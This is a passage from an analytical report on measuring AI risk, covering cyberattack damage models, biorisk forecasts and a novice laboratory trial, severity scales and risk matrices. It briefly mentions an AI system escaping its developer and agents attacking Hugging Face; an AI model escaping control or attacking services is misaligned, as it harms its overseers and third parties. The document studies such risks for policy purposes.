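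Even a perfect estimate of average yearly damage isn't enough to calculate the chance of a disaster. If each of the 45 successful attacks costs exactly $5 million, a billion-dollar attack never happens. But the average per attack is also $5 million if 1 attack in 1,000 costs $1 billion and the others cost about $4 million each. The chance of at least one billion-dollar attack is then about 4.4 percent a year (1 − 0.999⁴⁵). Expected damage is the same in both cases, but only the second could include a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines it.

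Analysts can avoid this problem by asking for the chance of each level of harm instead of an average. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for the probability of each level of severity over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. This approach shows the chance of a disaster, but it requires experts to estimate the rarest outcomes, which they know least about.

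### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors in nine risk models built for SaferAI. Each model covers one kind of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. The paper first estimates the yearly damage with little or no use of AI, and then how AI would change each factor.

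One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand payment. The researchers divided the attack into steps and estimated the chance that each would succeed, including a 65 percent chance of spreading through the company's network and an 80 percent chance of encrypting its data once attackers got that far. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gave an overall success rate of 6.4 percent. With 10 groups, 200 attacks per group and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the estimated damage came to $102 million a year.

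The data behind these estimates vary widely. Murray and colleagues assumed that 30 percent of victims pay the ransom, in line with two of their sources, while a survey by the security company Sophos suggested that at least 56 percent do. Sophos also reported that the average recovery cost for the smallest companies it surveyed rose from $160,000 to $1.2 million in one year. A threefold error in one factor is therefore realistic even before adding the effect of AI.

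To connect ability with harm, the researchers chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI system that could do a given task and all the easier ones. They could then convert a test score into expected damage.

They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to do this for the ransomware model, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then discussed the results with the others and answered again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. One expert, who had apparently ignored the figure without AI, gave an estimate only a third as large.

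This process took so much time that the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other eight risk models. They also tried the simulated experts on the ransomware model, where their probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Replacing the experts could therefore change the damage estimate by more than the factor of 9 in the invented example.

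The best AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine risk models and reduced it in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the simulated experts' ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the original estimates without AI, with fewer very high values, and this alone lowers an average. The apparent reduction may therefore come partly from the method.

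Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think comparisons between risks can help set priorities. Their models leave out most of what defenders might do in response, and assume that criminals can use the AI without safeguards. A developer could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards, but would then have five uncertain estimates to multiply. The method also does not suit entirely new kinds of attack, because there is no earlier damage to compare them with.

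### From expected damage to a threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, went a step further and tried to derive minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For each kind of cyberattack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. They subtract the harm without AI from the harm with it and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a number for how the developer releases the model. This number is 1 for a public service, lower if the developer vets its users, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

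Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so an analyst who started from reported losses would get a result about 30 times lower. Anterola and colleagues set most of the other values themselves and describe them as illustrative.

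With these values, a public release of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion in harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public service gives them. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the same calculation gives about $13 billion in added harm. A public release would exceed the $1 billion limit in either case, but the effective access a developer could allow attackers would differ by a factor of five.

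The $1 billion limit is a poor match for the calculation because SB 53 applies it to damage from a single incident, while the calculation gives a yearly total for all attacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference. Adding $1 billion to $500 billion in yearly damage is an increase of just 0.2 percent, so a model could exceed the limit by making many ordinary crimes slightly easier.

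Anterola and colleagues write that their lowest threshold would stand even if the estimates of harm changed. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, even if it usually fails. They chose this point because no model had completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. This threshold has a practical advantage, because outsiders can check whether a model completes the attack. But it also means that one of the most direct attempts to derive a capability threshold from expected harm produced a threshold based on an observed jump in ability.

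Even measurements of ability are imprecise. A model that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent. The rate also rises when testers let the model use more computation, so anyone setting a threshold has to specify how much to allow.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Analysts have no comparable record of biological attacks, so they rely more on forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

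The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Expected deaths would then rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. These estimates translate capability directly into harm, in the form needed for a risk threshold.

But the forecast does not necessarily measure how much risk the models would add. An expert might think that a world with such capable models would also have better laboratory equipment or more people trying to misuse biology, and part of the increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent could come from those changes. To estimate the effect of releasing its own model, a company would need a forecast that compares two worlds that differ only in whether the model is released.

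### A laboratory trial with novices

Experiments can test part of the path from ability to harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models available in mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled the steps needed to produce a virus.

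The trial's main measure was how many people completed the core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), so the trial found no significant uplift on this measure.

The study also could not rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the rate, so that about 10 people succeeded in the AI group against 5 in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. An analyst who used this result in a risk model could be off by more than a factor of three in either direction on the success rate alone.

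Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant across all participants. An analysis that combined the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets past one step is more likely to reach the next.

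Tests on computers had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models improved substantially and beat experts on several sets of problems, though the models alone often did even better. But in the laboratory trial, people struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A high test score can therefore overstate how much a model helps people in a laboratory. Newer models may be easier to use as well as more knowledgeable, so the results from mid-2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

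The next step, from laboratory success to an epidemic, still depends on forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial's results. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

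A fivefold effect in the laboratory could double the overall risk if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of that risk, because the model would multiply only their share by five (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters may have had other reasons, but the example shows why a developer can't just multiply the risk of an epidemic by the uplift it measures.

Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, predicted the trial's results better than experts in biosecurity or virology did. One trial is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on the median expert's estimate of 1.5 percent.

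### Useful discipline or false precision

The best argument for rough numbers is that they make disagreements specific. Two people who disagree about whether a model is "dangerous" may find that they agree about how much it helps attackers but disagree about how many attackers there are. They can then look for evidence on the number of attackers. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence even before anyone chooses a number.

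Readers can also check a numerical estimate against other data, which they cannot do with a rating of "high". Murray and colleagues estimated that the ten ransomware groups in their model together collect about $20 million a year. Those groups have about 100 members in total, and the researchers estimated that about 3,000 people work in the business. If everyone earns about the same, total ransom payments should be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

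The opposing argument is that people will treat a rough number as a measurement. A precise figure could also lend credibility to the artificially low estimates that Koessler and colleagues warn of in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Suppose a company's honest estimate is $1 billion in yearly damage and its limit is $500 million. If it lowers each of the four factors by 20 percent, the estimate falls to $410 million (0.8⁴ = 0.41). None of these changes would look unreasonable when each factor could be three times too high or too low.

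The uncertainty remains when a company leaves out the numbers and sets a capability threshold by judgement. The company still has to assume something about how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do, but outsiders can't see what it assumed. It is therefore better to address the danger of false precision by publishing ranges and assumptions, and having someone other than the developer check them, than by making no estimates.

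An estimate is more useful the further it is from the limit. In the cybercrime example, independent errors gave a range of $25 million to about $2 billion. If the limit is $5 billion, the whole range is below it. If the limit is $500 million, the estimate can't show whether the model exceeds it, and the company has to use its judgement or find better data. Better data on one factor would not help much. Even if the company knew the number of groups exactly, the combined error would fall only from a factor of 9 to about 6.7.

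On current evidence, rough numbers are useful for comparing cyber risks and finding the assumptions that matter most, but they are too imprecise for an estimate slightly below a limit to justify a release on its own. For biology, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios instead of numbers in such cases.

### What data would settle the question

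For cybercrime, researchers could test risk models by publishing predictions and comparing them with what happens. If about 90 percent of outcomes fell within the models' 90 percent ranges over several years, it would be much harder to argue that the models are falsely precise. If most fell outside, regulators would have good reason to ignore the models' estimates. Two teams could also model the same attack independently to see how far their estimates differ.

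These tests need better records. Jackson and colleagues report that sources disagree widely about the damage from attacks, and that databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. Attackers rarely publicise failures, so researchers also know little about how often attacks fail. As more criminals adopt AI, it will become harder to find out how they would do without it, so governments and companies have a reason to collect this information soon. Koessler and colleagues also recommend gathering data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are more common than disasters.

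Developers already have some of the data for more ordinary harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combines test results with estimates of how often a subject comes up in real use. In its example about self-harm, Claude 3 Haiku passes 97.8 percent of tests and the subject comes up about 5 times in 10,000, so the expected failure rate is about 1 in 100,000 (0.022 × 0.0005). A developer with many millions of conversations could check such a prediction against its own records.

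Nobody can check a forecast of a rare epidemic in that way. The chance of 20 years passing without one is 74 percent if the yearly risk is 1.5 percent, and 94 percent if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent. Twenty years without an epidemic would do little to show which estimate was right.

Researchers can instead test the steps that lead to harm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group. That is more than three times as many as in the 2025 trial. Researchers would also have to repeat the new trial with several models of different ability. If models with higher test scores consistently gave people more help in the laboratory, developers could use the scores to predict uplift. They would still need a separate estimate of how many people would try to cause an epidemic, which no trial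 of volunteers can provide.

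## Can different harms be put on one scale?

Risk models measure ransomware losses in dollars and epidemics in deaths. A company that wants to compare the two, or decide which of them is "severe", has to put both on one scale.

### The price of a life in existing definitions

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) rates the impact of 89 possible emergencies from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Its example figures for a rating of 5 are more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic cost.

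The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) defines a catastrophic incident in words rather than figures. Its definition, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, requires "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" that severely affect the population, the economy, national morale or government functions, among other things. This covers more kinds of harm than the British figures, but two officials could easily disagree about what is extraordinary.

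OpenAI's definition of severe harm has two figures, thousands of people dead or gravely injured and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar figure came first, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which described the number of people harmed only as "many individuals".

Dividing each money figure by the matching number of people gives an implied price per person. The table uses the lowest qualifying amounts, so "thousands" is 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" is $200 billion. It also includes California's SB 53 and the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025.

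| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, catastrophic | 1,000 deaths | £10 billion | £10 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | $200 billion | $100 million |
| California SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |

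Governments have official figures to compare these with, called the value of a statistical life. This is the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2024. The UK Department for Transport uses a little over £2 million.

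California's implied price is about one and a half times the American value, and OpenAI's is about seven times. Even if OpenAI meant 9,000 people and only $200 billion, the result would be $22 million per person. The gap is wider for injuries because the US Department of Transportation values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death, while SB 53 and OpenAI count the two equally.

None of these organisations set out to price a life. An event qualifies if it reaches either figure in a pair. Under SB 53, an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would reach neither figure, although most people would consider it worse than an attack that killed 51 people and damaged nothing, which would qualify. With a real exchange rate between lives and dollars, a court could add the two losses together. Legislators may also choose a round number for each kind of harm without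 thinking about the ratio. When New York lowered its casualty figure from 100 to 50 and kept the $1 billion, it doubled the implied price of a life, probably without anyone intending to.

The ratio still affects which dangers get attention. Suppose a company must choose between preventing a cyberattack that would cost $50 billion and preventing a chemical attack that would kill 3,000 people. Only the chemical attack is severe by OpenAI's definition. But at $13.7 million per life, $50 billion equals about 3,650 deaths, so the cyberattack would be slightly worse. Both would be catastrophic on the UK scale.

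OpenAI may have good reasons for setting the money figure so high. Insurance and public spending can replace lost money, but nothing can compensate the dead. The company also writes that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention. If it thinks financial losses deserve less weight than the official values give them, it could say so and let others debate the rate.

In the UK figures, deaths rise about fivefold from one level to the next and costs rise tenfold, so the implied price per death roughly doubles with each level.

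| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | Lowest cost divided by fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

The implied price of a death is close to the official British value in the middle of the scale and more than four times as high at the top. The government may want to give more weight to deaths in large disasters, as the Dutch nuclear rule does. But the register doesn't give that reason, and a simpler explanation is that tenfold steps are convenient for money.

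The scale appears to be unchanged in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" cyberattack still means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

### Rights, elections and loss of control

There are official rates for converting between lives and money, but no accepted rate for a rigged election or for unlawful surveillance of a million people. Under the EU AI Act, a breach of fundamental-rights law can count as a serious incident, but the Act does not specify how many breaches are as bad as one death.

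*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) puts human life and physical safety first, so it relies more on Guide 51 than on general risk-management standards. This settles which harms matter most but gives no rate for weighing them against other harms. A company that followed the priority strictly would have to spend any sum to prevent one death before it spent anything on protecting an election, which hardly anyone would accept.

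Defining severe harm in deaths and dollars can also exclude some harms from consideration. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might do enormous damage, but that damage would be hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

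Losing control of an AI system is even harder to place on a scale of harm, because it may or may not lead to any. A system that escapes its developer might do nothing, delete some files or kill everyone. Rating the harm requires guessing what would happen next, so two people who agree about the value of a life could still put loss of control at opposite ends of the scale.

The UK government has no common unit for different harms, so it scores each emergency from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, security and public behaviour, and combines the scores. The result depends heavily on how the scores are combined. In the earlier *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, the overall impact was the mean of five scores. The most severe consequences now drive the result, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

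Suppose one emergency scores 5 for deaths and 1 on each of four other dimensions, while another scores 3 on all five. The second ranks higher by mean score (3 against 1.8), but the first ranks higher by maximum score (5 against 3). The mean suits an official who cares about total disruption, while the maximum suits one who fears that an average will hide a severe harm of one kind.

### Sudden and gradual harm

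The UK register covers only "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government uses a separate process to assess "chronic" risks, which cause harm gradually.

This leaves out some very large harms. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) estimates that treatment-resistant infections kill 7,600 people in Britain a year, more than seven times the number needed for the top level. It also estimates that serious and organised crime costs at least £37 billion a year, which would also be catastrophic if it came from a single event. Neither appears on the register's chart of impact and likelihood.

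The separation suits emergency planners, who need to know how many ambulances to send. It is less suitable for AI, which could cause one huge disaster or a great many small frauds. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already referred to AI's challenges as a chronic risk. The guide to the edition published that July still classes AI as a chronic risk, although officials must now show how such risks make particular emergencies worse.

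### Direct and indirect deaths

The number of deaths also depends on how far one traces the consequences. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's death. Local authorities in Fukushima Prefecture attributed more than 2,000 other deaths, many among elderly evacuees, to the hardships that followed the disaster. The first count would be a 1 on the UK's scale for deaths, and the second would be a 5.

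The UK counts deaths "directly attributable" to an incident, while the EU AI Act also covers harm that a model leads to indirectly. The difference matters for AI because a cyberattack on a hospital may kill nobody directly but delay operations for thousands of patients, some of whom may die as a result. Counting only direct deaths would leave out most of these, but counting indirect deaths would require investigators to work out who would have died anyway.

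### Permanent and unlimited harm

Two disasters can cost the same but differ greatly in how long the damage lasts. A country that loses $300 billion in a financial crash may recover within a decade, while one that loses the same amount to an ecosystem collapse may never recover. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats irreversibility as a separate reason to include a risk in a safety framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists OpenAI's five criteria for including a capability, which also separate "severe" from "immediate or irreversible".

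The worst harms also exceed the top of most scales. In the UK's planning scenario for a pandemic, up to half the population falls ill. If 1 in 1,000 of those people died, the pandemic would kill about 34,000 people but get the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,001.

Human extinction raises a further difficulty. A 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people has the same expected number of deaths as a disaster certain to kill 8,000. Many people would treat the two as equally bad, while others would say extinction is far worse because it also prevents every future generation from existing. If those generations count, extinction could outweigh every other risk even at a tiny probability. Better data on AI would not resolve this moral disagreement.

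### The people who bear the harm

A thousand deaths would be about 1 in 69,000 people in the UK and about 1 in 400 in Iceland. A national scale copied from a large country would underrate disasters that could overwhelm a small country. The UK register also focuses on effects within the UK, even when the emergency happens abroad. That is reasonable for a national plan, but it would be a serious gap for an AI company with users in a hundred countries.

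Measuring harm in money gives less weight to harm suffered by poorer people. If a cyberattack causes fires that destroy 10,000 homes worth $100,000 each, the damage is $1 billion. If the homes are worth $5,000 each, the damage is $50 million, though just as many families are homeless. The UK government collects information on whether an emergency would hit vulnerable groups harder, but records it in words alongside the seven scores.

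### Severity and likelihood

"Severe risk" can mean a risk of something terrible or a high chance of something moderately bad. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" in its definition of systemic risk. "Severe harm" refers to the size of the harm, while "foreseeable and material" refers to the risk's likelihood and importance. If a risk is not systemic under this definition, a reader can't tell whether the harm would be small or just unlikely.

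This confusion matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. Better filters make a catastrophe less likely, while vaccine stockpiles make it smaller if it happens. The Frontier Model Forum separates the two when it writes that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that some harms are large enough to justify planning for them even if they are improbable.

### How ordered labels can reverse a ranking

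Many organisations avoid exact figures by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that these grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

Suppose that, under the UK bands, one emergency has a 4.9 percent chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people, while another has a 5.1 percent chance and would kill 201. Both score 4 for deaths, but the first scores 3 for likelihood and the second scores 4, because the band changes at 5 percent. The matrix therefore ranks the second emergency higher, even though its expected number of deaths is about 10, compared with 49 for the first.

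The UK government also assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, then plots them on the same matrix. A 10 percent chance is about 5.1 percent a year when spread over two years and about 2.1 percent a year over five. A cyberattack and a flood in the same column may therefore differ in annual likelihood by a factor of about 2.5.

Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than guessing. The next table adapts his example to a grid with two bands for probability, divided at 50 percent, and two for deaths, divided at 500. A risk is "low" if it falls in the lower band for both and "medium" if it falls in the lower band for only one.

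| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 350 | Low | 140 |
| B | 60% | 150 | Medium | 90 |
| C | 15% | 600 | Medium | 90 |

In these three cases, each extra 10 percentage points of likelihood comes with 100 fewer deaths. In any set of risks that follows this pattern, every "medium" risk has fewer expected deaths than every "low" one. A company that used the matrix to choose between a low and a medium risk would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

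The pattern matters for AI because the worst disasters are usually the least likely. Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Defenders of matrices can reply that planners discuss cases near a boundary and don't follow the colours blindly. That is probably true of a government department with time to consult experts, but it is less reassuring when a rating automatically decides whether a company may release a model.

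### How people read words of probability

The verbal labels in these grids can also mislead. The UK register calls a 5 to 25 percent chance "highly unlikely", following a standard used by British intelligence analysts. The government's 2026 guide calls the same range "High" for pandemics. Each label makes sense in context, because 25 percent is low for an ordinary event and high for a national catastrophe. But someone who saw only the labels would think the two documents gave different probabilities.

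Sherman Kent of the CIA described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Later experiments found similar confusion among the public. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel. The panel gives its terms fixed meanings, such as a chance of at least 90 percent for "very likely". Readers tended to choose figures closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, but were more accurate when the sentence included the numbers as well as the words.

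There is less evidence on how people read words for severity, but no reason to expect them to agree more. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition, in numbers or in words. A company could easily adopt the remedy that worked for the climate panel by printing a range of deaths or dollars next to each label.

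### The nuclear event scale

Other fields have built public scales for dangerous events. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it.

Officials rate an event in three ways: by its effects on people and the environment, by the damage to barriers and controls inside the plant, and by how many layers of safety failed. The third is useful when nobody is hurt. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled several safety systems without releasing radiation, and it still received a 3. It would be good for an AI scale to copy this feature. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a scale based only on casualties would have put the attack at the bottom, even though important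 safeguards had failed.

The scale has had problems at the top. Japanese officials first rated Fukushima 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident began. This gave it the same rating as Chernobyl, although they estimated that it had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. Level 7 begins at the equivalent of several tens of thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. If it began at 50,000 terabecquerels and each higher level began at ten times the one before, Fukushima would be at about level 8 and Chernobyl, at 5.2 million, would be at level 9.

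The geophysicist David Smythe proposed replacing INES with an open-ended scale, like earthquake magnitude, calculated directly from the amount of radioactivity released. This would avoid the ceiling and leave officials less discretion, but a near miss like Vandellòs would get no rating because no radioactivity escaped.

INES also excludes malicious acts. An AI scale would have to include them, since many of the disasters developers fear begin with someone misusing a model.

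### The Torino scale

Astronomers adopted the Torino scale for asteroids in 1999. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth with the energy of the impact. A 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could destroy a small area, and a 4 means the same chance of devastation across a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

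A Torino rating can therefore change when the danger itself has not. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in early 2025, when astronomers estimated about a 3 percent chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032. The rating soon fell to 0, although the asteroid was as large as before, because more observations of its path had ruled out almost any chance of a collision.

This is a sensible design for telling the public how much to worry. It is less useful to an emergency planner, who needs separate estimates of how likely the collision is and how many people it would kill. The public has also misread the scale. In 2005 astronomers made its descriptions less alarming, and the middle levels now refer to attention from astronomers instead of concern.

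The Torino scale also ignores most differences in timing. Specialists therefore use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid's chance of impact with the background chance of an equally large impact before that date:

Palermo rating = log₁₀(chance of impact ÷ (yearly background rate × years until impact)).

Suppose an asteroid has a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in ten years, and objects that large hit the Earth once every 10,000 years on average. The background chance over the ten years is 0.1 percent, so the ratio is 10 and the rating is 1. An AI company could make the same comparison only for dangers that have a background rate, such as cybercrime.

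### Grades for AI incidents

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposes ordered categories for AI events. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an AI incident, which is an event that has caused harm, directly or indirectly. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or serious harm to health. An AI disaster disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

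The categories include rights and the environment as well as deaths and property, so officials do not have to convert every harm into money. But they are so broad that one death and 900 deaths could both be serious incidents. Whether an event is a disaster also depends on where it happens, because an attack that a rich country could manage might overwhelm a poor one. That is a fair way to describe how badly a society has suffered, but it makes harms harder to compare between countries.

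The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read incident reports and rate the severity of several kinds of harm separately, including physical, economic and psychological harm. Users can then distinguish an incident that mainly hurt people from one that mainly cost money. However, the ratings depend on the quality of the reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a spectacular failure than a thousand wrongly rejected loan applications.

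Both systems grade harm that has occurred, except in the OECD's category for hazards. Neither specifies in advance how much harm a developer should tolerate.

### A scale in factors of ten

The best argument for a common scale is that it doesn't have to be precise. The harms people fear from AI range from one death to the death of all 8 billion people. If each level starts at ten times as many deaths as the one below, ten levels cover that range, from level 0 (1 to 9 deaths) to level 9 (1 billion or more). Disagreements about the monetary value of a life are small by comparison. The official British and American values differ by roughly a factor of five, so switching between them when converting a financial loss into deaths moves the loss by one level at most.

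The table shows where the earlier definitions would fall if $10 million of damage counted as one death. Injuries count as deaths here because the definitions treat them alike.

| Definition | Level by people | Level by money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 | 2 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | 2 | 2 |
| UK register, catastrophic | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI, severe harm | 3 | 4 |

The implied prices differed by a factor of ten, but each pair now falls on the same level or neighbouring ones. The scale also shows that California's law starts to apply about two levels below OpenAI's definition. This larger disagreement is hard to see when both harms are called "catastrophic" or "severe".

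Steps of ten also limit the errors that Cox described. If both likelihood and severity rise tenfold from one band to the next, a planner can rank risks by adding their two band numbers. A risk with a total of 5 can still be smaller than one with a total of 4, but by less than a factor of ten. If the totals differ by 2 or more, the ranking is always correct, provided each risk is in the correct bands.

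That condition is hard to meet. In the 2025 UK register, water infrastructure failure had an impact rating of 1 (minor). In 2026 the government raised it to 5 (catastrophic) after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. On the economic cost scale, those levels differ by at least a factor of 1,000. If experts can change a familiar hazard's rating that much between editions, estimates for new AI hazards could be wrong by several levels. But this uncertainty is also an argument against a finer scale, which would only report the same guesses in more detail.

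Converting between money and lives does not work for the largest disasters. The world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year. At $10 million per death, losing all of it would equal only about 11 million deaths, so a purely financial loss of that size could not rank above level 7. Official values for a death come from small changes in individual risk and were never meant for losses this large. It would be better to count only deaths at the top levels.

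A rough scale would be good enough for deciding which dangers to study first or how to divide a safety budget. It would be a poor basis for a legal duty, because a company whose model might cause harm near the boundary between two levels would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower one.

The scale would also need notes beside the number, such as how likely the harm is, whether it is permanent and who would bear it. Loss of control could have its own grade, based on how many safeguards failed, as in the third part of INES. Harm to rights would remain the hardest to include, because officials who gave mass surveillance a level would be equating it with a certain number of deaths. They might reasonably decline to assign a level and describe the harm in words instead.

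## Should there be one vocabulary?

A scale of harm is useful only if people interpret its ratings the same way. Readers of AI safety documents already interpret the word "threshold" differently, and some of the resulting mistakes have been documented.

### Misreadings and their costs

The Future of Life Institute compares eight companies' practices with the EU Code. Under "risk tolerance", it describes Anthropic's 2025 capability thresholds as a "qualitative boundary of acceptable risks". Anthropic could still release a model past that boundary if it strengthened its safeguards, and it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Someone who read only the quoted phrase would conclude that Anthropic considered any model past the boundary unacceptable.

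The Institute's next sentence is more accurate. It puts the upper bound at the risk Anthropic would accept under its existing safeguards, which is a defensible summary. But a reader comparing eight columns of small print can easily miss the qualification.

One row down, the Institute lists the same Anthropic levels as "key risk indicators". SaferAI's framework, which uses the same terms, keeps these indicators separate from the risk tolerance. If one level serves as both indicator and tolerance, nobody can check whether the indicator keeps the company within its risk tolerance. The entry for Meta has a similar problem, because it calls Meta's levels "risk thresholds" and then a "three-layered capability threshold".

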